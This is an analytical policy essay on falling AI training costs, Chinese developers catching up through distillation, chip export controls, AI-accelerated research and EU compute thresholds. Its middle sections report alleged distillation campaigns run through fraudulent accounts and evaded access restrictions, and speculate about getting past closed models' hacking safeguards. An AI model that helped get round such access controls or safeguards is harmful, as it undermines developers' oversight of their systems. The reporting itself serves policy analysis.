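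These figures don't measure training cost, which can rise while the cost of running a model falls. Suppose a developer trains a model half the size on four times as many tokens. By the usual formula, training compute doubles, but the finished model uses half as much compute per token. Developers have been doing something like this. In open-weight models, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Prices also depend on competition and on how much investors are willing to lose.

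Using a model doesn't make someone a developer, but the price of use still matters for misuse because it affects how many people can afford a capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the level of GPT-4

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out, and V3 passed GPT-4's ECI score. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

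6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 6.4 times as much as a model that reached its level 21 months later. The compute needed to reach that level therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year.

GPT-4's training compute is uncertain. If OpenAI used half as much as Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell 1.9-fold per year, and if it used twice as much, the compute needed fell 4.2-fold per year. V3 also outperformed GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 would have taken less compute than V3 used.

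Chip-hours fell more than compute. The leaked figures for GPT-4 come to about 57 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The drop was twentyfold because DeepSeek needed 6.4 times fewer operations and each of its chips performed about 3.2 times as many per hour. The dollar saving was probably smaller, because an hour on a newer chip costs more.

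### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million in DeepSeek's technical report is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It covers the final run, including the stage that taught the model to handle longer documents and the training after that. According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It therefore also leaves out any failed runs before the final one, as well as the salaries of the people who did the work.

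An estimate based on rental prices includes only a small part of what the hardware would cost to buy. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. At $36,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for an H100, buying them would cost about $74 million.

The cost of a final training run leaves out the research behind it, which could easily cost more than the run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's final run accounted for a quarter of its spending on research compute, the total was over $22 million, excluding staff pay.

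DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run for a company that already has a good team, a tested recipe and access to chips. It is far too low as an estimate of what it would cost to become a company that can do what DeepSeek did. Comparing it with the reported $100 million for GPT-4 is also risky, since the two figures may not cover the same things.

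### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper to train

One pair of models can't establish a trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects broader estimates, including two by Ho and colleagues and others by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. They all measure how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability:

| Study | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
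|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50, across model families |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

The article's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with the caveat that this guess might change from day to day. It gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

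The ranges are so wide partly because few models have a known training compute, a known release date and scores on the same tests. Some researchers choose a capability level and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute, but a line through a handful of points can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would mean the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The difference arose because the two companies had different methods at the same time.

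The same problem affects comparisons between leaders and followers. In Epoch AI's May data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 on the ECI with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and three months later a new version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 4 × 10^24. That DeepSeek needed only about an eighth of the compute is evidence of what it could do, but not of how fast the whole field was improving.

Other researchers fit a statistical model of compute, time and capability. These models usually assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut Ho and colleagues' estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Most of the estimates also include little data on reinforcement learning and other post-training.

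To convert a fall in compute into a fall in dollars, an analyst has to multiply it by the improvement in hardware, which Epoch AI forecasts at about 1.3-fold a year. The best guess of 10-fold then becomes 13-fold. Roodman and Bye got the same number for the price of use, but this is a coincidence, and it makes the two costs even easier to confuse.

A regulator can use these rates to estimate how long a small developer has to wait. Suppose a leader reaches some level and another company can spend only a hundredth as much:

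waiting time = log(100) / log(yearly fall in cost)

At 13-fold a year, the company has to wait 1.8 years, with an 80% range of 1.1 to 4.8 years. A company that can spend a tenth of the original cost waits half as long. The estimate is too imprecise to support a rule that assumes small developers will reach this level by a particular date, but it does suggest that they will reach it within a few years.

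### How much of the progress depends on scale

Anyone who uses a single yearly rate assumes that a better method saves small and large developers the same share of their compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without newer methods. They also compared two kinds of neural network at different scales: the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time.

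At small scale, all the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, however. Extrapolating to a typical budget for 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the researchers estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers;
- 3.7-fold from a better split of compute between parameters and training data;
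- about 2.6-fold from everything else.

Because the savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their logarithms, and the first two savings account for 88% of the logarithmic total. Both grow with the size of the training run. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the combined saving might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over the same period. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones.

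This estimate is a bold extrapolation. The researchers' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to estimate savings at up to 10^23 FLOP. They didn't run experiments on training data, and they left out reinforcement learning. They also found little information on how best to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap with the Transformer.

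Even if the result is right, it is a weaker barrier for today's followers than it first appears, because they already use Transformers and DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 budget in the study. Gundlach and colleagues make the related point that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. For DeepSeek or Moonshot, the barrier depends on whether the next big improvement needs more compute than they have. A university with a few dozen chips is in a much worse position.

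In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Combining the newest data and recipe improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 per year, well below most other estimates.

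Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show savings that appear only at scale. But careful data selection might matter less for large models, which can also learn from poorer text. If progress comes mainly from data, followers benefit as long as the best datasets are public, as the ones in this study were. They may not benefit from the data that leaders buy. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments.

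People also disagree about whether some of the estimates measure training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures, which all imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, agree only by accident. By its account, two concern training and are misleading for different reasons, while the third concerns the cost of using a model and mostly reflects distillation. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three older model families that used neither distillation nor synthetic data, and still finds that some needed over ten times as much compute as others to reach the same score.

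The highest headline figure is for followers. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* looks at the cost of reaching levels that somebody has already reached, though the discussion there gives reasons to think 60-fold is too high. DeepSeek-V3's 2.8-fold is near the bottom of the published estimates. For planning, threefold to tenfold a year seems reasonable, with the lower end safer for a developer that can't learn from a stronger model's outputs.

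### More developers at a fixed level, few at the frontier

If training gets cheaper for everyone, who benefits? Pilz, Heim and Brown treat a model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on compute. As hardware and methods improve, the same money buys more performance. This has two effects:

- The **access effect**: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
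- The **performance effect**: a given budget buys better performance, including for the developers with the largest budgets.

DeepSeek shows both effects. It reached GPT-4's level with a sixth of the compute, which is the access effect. The performance effect appeared later, between May and December 2025, when its best ECI score rose from 142.2 to 146.5 while the estimated training compute of its models rose by only 5%. But the best score from any developer also rose over those months, from 147.3 to 153.5.

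A hypothetical example shows how this affects the counts. Two developers can each spend $1 billion on training a model, eight can each spend $100 million, and 30 can each spend $10 million. Reaching a fixed level of capability initially costs $500 million. That cost falls fourfold a year, roughly the combined effect of a threefold saving in compute and cheaper hardware. The two leaders triple their budgets every year, while the other developers' budgets stay the same.

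| Year | Cost of the fixed level | Developers that can afford it | Cost of matching the leaders | Developers that can afford that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | 2 | $1 billion | 2 |
| 1 | $125 million | 2 | $3 billion | 2 |
| 2 | $31 million | 10 | $9 billion | 2 |
| 3 | $8 million | 40 | $27 billion | 2 |

After three years, 40 developers can reach a level that only two could afford at the start. Those two are still the only developers at the frontier. They now spend 27 times as much, and each dollar buys 64 times as much, so their current models would have cost $1.7 trillion to train at the original prices.

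Better efficiency alone would never end the two leaders' lead in this example, because it helps all developers equally. The others would have to raise their budgets faster than the leaders or find better methods. If all 40 developers tripled their budgets every year, ten would be at the fixed level in year 1 and all 40 in year 2, but only two would still be at the frontier.

The real world differs from the example in ways that help both leaders and followers. Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly keep their methods secret, so efficiency gains don't reach everyone at once. Some also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute. But a developer that publishes its weights removes the training cost for everyone else. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone who wants a model at GPT-4's level can download one.

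### Whether diminishing returns let followers converge

The example assumes that the leaders' extra spending keeps producing useful improvements. If each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain, smaller developers might end up with models almost as good. Pilz and colleagues accept this possibility and compare it to the performance ceiling in reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s and a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little.

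Whether followers converge depends on how one measures the gap. Researchers often measure a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute^(−0.093). If a follower's removable loss is 1.00, a leader with ten times the compute is at 0.81, a gap of 0.19. If both become 100 times more efficient, they reach 0.65 and 0.53, a gap of about 0.13. The gap in loss has shrunk by about a third, although the leader still has ten times the compute.

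On a scale like the ECI, followers may not converge with the leaders. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, as in Epoch AI's simplified picture, the gap stays constant as long as the ratio between the leaders' and followers' compute does. It widens if the leaders' budgets grow faster. If new methods also work better at larger scale, the gap widens even with constant budgets. Even a small difference in loss can separate a model that finishes a difficult task from one that fails halfway through.

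There is some evidence for convergence. By March 2026, four companies were almost level in Arena's user votes. More compute hasn't reliably produced a lead, since Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower on the ECI. Growth in the largest known training runs has also slowed, which would make sense if developers had found that scaling them further brought too little benefit.

The evidence for lasting leads is stronger. Stanford HAI found that the performance gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models have also kept the frontier moving, adding 14 points a year to the top ECI score, compared with only 6 for models without reasoning. So when one way of using compute brought slower gains, OpenAI was the first to find another. Followers copied it within months, but the frontier had advanced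 by then.

The difference in resources is also still large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. These are single sites, not national totals, and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. But a developer with less compute can run fewer experiments to find the next method, even if it has enough to copy the last one.

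Diminishing returns probably make models look more alike on everyday tasks, where the best ones are already close to a ceiling. On the hardest tasks, new methods have so far appeared before the old ones stopped producing gains. If progress at the frontier came to a lasting halt, the level followers had to reach would stay fixed, and each year's drop in the cost of reaching it would let more of them match the leaders.

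## Checking whether followers depend on the leaders

Two followers can have the same scores and trail the frontier by six months for different reasons. One does its own research, but more slowly. The other trains on answers from the leaders' models, so it can't pick up a new skill until a leader has released a model that has it. If the frontier slowed down, the independent follower could take the lead, while the dependent one would probably stall near the level of the models it learns from. The dependent follower's lag could also grow if the leaders cut off its access. Projecting a measured lag into the future therefore involves an assumption about whether the follower depends on the leaders.

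### Training on another model's answers

Distillation is the usual way to learn from a stronger model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, calls the stronger model the teacher and the model that trains on its outputs the student. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense of the word, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other possible token. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, so they train the student to imitate the finished answers.

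Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its open model Olmo 3. The dispute is about developers that take outputs from a company that forbids it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes four ways to use a stronger model:

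- generating synthetic training data, including new tasks;
- getting it to write out its reasoning, which the student then imitates;
- filtering errors and duplicates out of existing data;
- grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning (RL).

A student model that only imitates its teacher has little chance of surpassing it. When the teacher instead grades the student's attempts, the student learns from its own work and might find solutions that the teacher can recognise but not produce.

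### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses and request metadata. For Moonshot, one of the three developers, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

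CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table divides that total among the three developers on the assumption that their exchanges were equally long.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Implied tokens | Skills allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading for RL |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer vision |
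| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |

A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1, though CNAS argues it would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek's alleged share is smaller than the R1 dataset.

Larger alleged volumes also don't correspond to better results. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took the most from Claude and DeepSeek took the least, but in the September ECI data MiniMax's best score was 147.8 and DeepSeek's was 155.2. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic could count only what it had detected by February and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions.

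The US government then took up the accusations. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent agencies a memo about distillation by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategies. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, according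 to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

None of the three companies had replied to Anthropic when TechInformed reported the February accusations. In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) also quotes AI experts who objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China insisted its AI industry had progressed independently. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral,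 widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Xian's argument rebuts the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 out of Fable. Even counting from Fable 5's first release in June, Moonshot had only five weeks, which is too short to train such a large model from scratch. But distillation can come at the very end of training. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, training on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could do in under 14 hours. Collecting Fable's answers would probably take longer than training on them. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

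Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check its logs. But OpenAI has described similar activity, and so has Google, though Google didn't name the companies. Large-scale collection of outputs probably took place, but we can't tell from the accusations how much it improved anyone's models.

### What analysts have measured

CNAS, which wants a crackdown on distillation, describes the experiment that would show whether followers depend on the leaders. Someone would have to train a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts don't have the model or either dataset, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

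They can measure distillation when the teacher and student are both known. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
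| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but lost much more of its skill at science, especially the small students. In Epoch AI's comparison, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Measuring the benefit on a single benchmark can therefore greatly overstate it. On a broader set of tests, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens. Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper bound on the benefit of distillation, because distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method. Overall, it guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

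Analysts have only indirect clues about the accused developers' own models. One method compares the words and phrases a model uses unusually often with those that other models use. Based on this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on text from DeepSeek's.

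Kimi K3's uneven results, strong on website code and weak on hacking, prompted another inference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about programming, agentic tasks and general knowledge. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so such a dataset would contain few examples of hacking. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks at the expense of general ability. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.)

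The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but Kimi K3 was also far behind on the hardest mathematics, which safeguards don't block. In June, before Kimi K3 came out, CNAS had warned that uneven scores could be explained equally well by developers with limited resources concentrating on the skills that customers pay for. GLM-5.3, released weeks after Kimi K3, also casts doubt on The Decoder's explanation. It built working exploits almost as often as Mythos in Anthropic's tests, and Z.ai credited RL and new training environments. Unless Z.ai got past the safeguards on closed models, GLM-5.3 didn't learn this skill by copying their answers.

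### Whether followers can compete with less compute

According to Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, the followers' biggest handicap is compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A better method that helps both sides equally leaves the leader with the same tenfold advantage, so Epoch AI asks which strategies help followers more than leaders.

A follower could try to invent better methods, and a shortage of compute gives it a reason to take risks on ideas that save compute. DeepSeek has produced several well-known ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed the modern Transformer-based language model, the laws relating compute to performance, and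 reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to have the advantage in talent and invention.

Copying the leaders' methods is more promising. Seven months after DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a program that scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used about half the compute. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of o1, partly because OpenAI had shown it could be done. Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in every era, in which a leader jumps ahead and others work out how it did so and close the gap.

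Copying takes time, however. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do research even if they copy. Leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their weights, and researchers move in both directions between leaders and followers.

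Distillation is the only strategy that Epoch AI expects to favour followers substantially. But small student models lose skills, popular benchmarks can overstate their ability, and reasoning across many kinds of task still requires large-scale RL. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it, though it acknowledges that the evidence is thin.

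Losing access to the leaders' models might delay a follower by roughly six months to a year. This estimate assumes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, and that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls threefold to tenfold a year for other reasons. The real delay would probably be shorter, because followers would keep the data they already have and could distil one another's open-weight models.

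### Chips, clusters and withheld models

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. CNAS lists three ways around the shortage: smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and making chips in China. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and says Chinese developers have stayed close because of talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic benefits from the controls, but Epoch AI also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Epoch AI is less certain about the longer term, when China may catch up in making chips.

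Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That is true of RL on tasks written by a stronger model, but much less so of plain imitation, as the 14-hour example shows. Chip controls therefore do more to keep followers from running experiments and large training runs than to keep them from copying answers.

The size of a developer's largest cluster determines how quickly it can finish a big training run. At equal utilisation, a run that took 100 days on Colossus 2 would take almost four years on Huawei's site in Horinger, which has 7% of the capacity. A follower could combine several sites, but that is harder to do efficiently. Epoch AI reported in April that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and expected the leaders to have data centres with millions of chips soon. It quoted Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie as saying that the gap between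 American and Chinese AI might be widening.

Leaders can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or hide the models' reasoning. A follower that relies on distillation then has to learn from a weaker teacher. Withholding a model loses the leader revenue, so leaders are unlikely to withhold every model for long.

### When the frontier speeds up

Leaders may gain a further advantage by using their best models for their own research. In April, Epoch AI considered this effect noticeable but not game-changing. The evaluation group METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR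 wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including all developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

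Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. The estimate also covers only one company and only tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Followers can use AI in their research too. According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Clark describes a demonstration in which Kimi K3 wrote a compiler for AI chips that beat standard compilers on some workloads. But leaders can use their newest models before anyone else, and they have more chips to run them on.

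If the frontier does speed up, a constant time lag means a growing capability gap:

capability gap = time lag × speed of the frontier

Suppose a leader scores 160 on the ECI and has been gaining 14 points a year. Two followers are six months behind, at 153. The leader's pace then doubles to 28 points a year. Follower A stays six months behind, while follower B keeps gaining 14 points a year.

| Months after the speed-up | Leader's score | A's score | A's gap | A's lag | B's score | B's gap | B's lag |
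|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 points | 6 months | 153 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 174 | 160 | 14 points | 6 months | 160 | 14 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 188 | 174 | 14 points | 6 months | 167 | 21 points | 9 months |
| 18 | 202 | 188 | 14 points | 6 months | 174 | 28 points | 12 months |

Follower A's gap doubles from 7 points to 14 even though its lag stays the same. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, the leader's model can at first complete tasks 2.6 times as long as A's can, and later tasks seven times as long. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the gap would grow to only about 10 points.

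The two followers are identical for the first six months, because both are still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. During that time, an analyst who looked only at the lag would see no change. The gap shows the leader's acceleration immediately, so a tracker should report both the lag and the gap.

### Telling independent from dependent catching up

The clearest sign of independence would be a follower reaching a new level first on private tests. That hasn't happened on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Over that period, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. But an independent follower with a tenth of the compute would probably trail too, so trailing doesn't prove dependence.

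A better test is whether followers take longer, counting from the end of the leader's training, to match models that the leader held back longer before release. Suppose a leader releases one model two months after finishing training and another after eight months. A follower that learns from released models might match each one six months after its release, which is eight months after the end of training for the first model and fourteen for the second. An independent follower might take ten months for both, because the release date doesn't affect its progress.

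Even if the times when followers catch up tracked leaders' release dates, that wouldn't prove distillation, because followers also learn from a release what is possible and get clues about how to do it. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs a case in which a leader announces a new capability but doesn't release the model publicly. Mythos Preview comes close, since only selected partners had access to it. Z.ai roughly matched its ability to build exploits within five months of the announcement. This suggests that Z.ai caught up on this skill independently, but it could have learned from public models in the meantime. A proper test would need several such cases and the dates when the leaders finished training, which they seldom publish.

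## Deciding what a higher count or a shorter lag should change in the rules

If the EU's list of systemic-risk models grew from 20 to 40 in a year, the right response would depend on where the extra 20 came from.

If companies already on the list had released all the extra models, the European Commission would be supervising the right companies but would have too few testers. If the extra models came from companies that had passed 10^25 FLOP only because compute had become cheap, most of the models would be far behind the frontier, and the Commission would do better to drop them than to hire people to test them. If they came from companies that had caught up with the leaders, they would all belong on the list, and the Commission would need more staff and would have to start supervising companies it barely knows.

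A shorter lag may not change the list. If followers used to take nine months to match a leader and now take four, the same companies are ahead, but defenders have less than half the time to prepare, so the duties should start earlier.

By late 2026 there was some evidence for each of these changes, and the strongest was for the spread of a fixed level of capability. A new threshold can't reverse that spread, because anyone can already download a model at GPT-5's level. Most reforms can affect only the next dangerous capability.

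### Keeping, raising or moving the compute threshold

The simplest response to a higher count is to keep the threshold and hire more people. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation takes one person-year, such as four people working for three months, 36 people doing nothing else could evaluate 36 new models a year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from the 36 publicly known at the end of 2025, or about 43 new models a year. The top of the forecast range would mean 90 new models a year and require 90 evaluators, who would probably still cost less than one large training run.

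So the EU could reasonably keep the threshold if these forecasts are roughly right, but they may not be. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for dates up to August 2026. Its projections ranged from 25 to 2,007.

Qualified people are also harder to find than money. The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Such a body could draw on the industry's experts, but the companies might capture it.

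Hiring also doesn't solve the problem of old models, which would still take up officials' time.

Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The change would bring the EU into line with California, New York and South Korea. Mistral would no longer be covered, judging by its known training runs.

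But most of Anthropic's frontier models would also drop out, according to the company's own account of their training compute, so the Commission's list would be shorter but worse.

Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with cheap post-training. They saw no sign of that in 2025. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, may now be a sign of it, although its post-training may not have been cheap.

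A higher fixed threshold also goes out of date. At the historical growth rate, raising it tenfold delays this by about 18 months, or longer if growth has slowed.

A relative threshold wouldn't need this kind of updating. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would cover a steady number of models each year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

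But one company's announcement could then change other developers' duties. The largest publicly known run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If a developer revealed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 would fall below it without becoming less capable. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to influence the threshold, and suggest that regulators could follow the trend across many frontier models instead of the single largest run. That would make the threshold harder to manipulate but would still miss a follower that needs less compute.

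All three options assume that a regulator can find the important developers by following their compute. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), that assumption comes from the period when progress depended mainly on ever larger pre-training runs. Those runs required huge amounts of chips and energy, so regulators could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what their models could do. The more progress comes from other methods, the less regulators can learn from any compute threshold.

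### Classifying models by what they can do

A regulator could instead test the models directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a test for the EU. The summary in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes these steps:

1. Choose benchmarks for different general skills, such as GPQA Diamond for science and HumanEval for programming.
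2. Weight them using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which models differ most.
3. Choose a reference model and use it to set the threshold for the combined score.
4. Update the method every six months.

A test like this could cover Moonshot AI and DeepSeek however little compute they used. But the regulator would have to choose benchmarks that measure the specific abilities it is worried about, such as hacking. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos Preview on science questions but not at building exploits.

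Another weakness is that tests can't be run until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if discovering a dangerous capability triggers new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. This is a serious problem because much of what the public knows about these risks comes from developers. The problem is smaller if the regulator runs the tests, but a developer could still withhold the tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance.

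The EU can also designate individual models. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the law, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive. Under the Act, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

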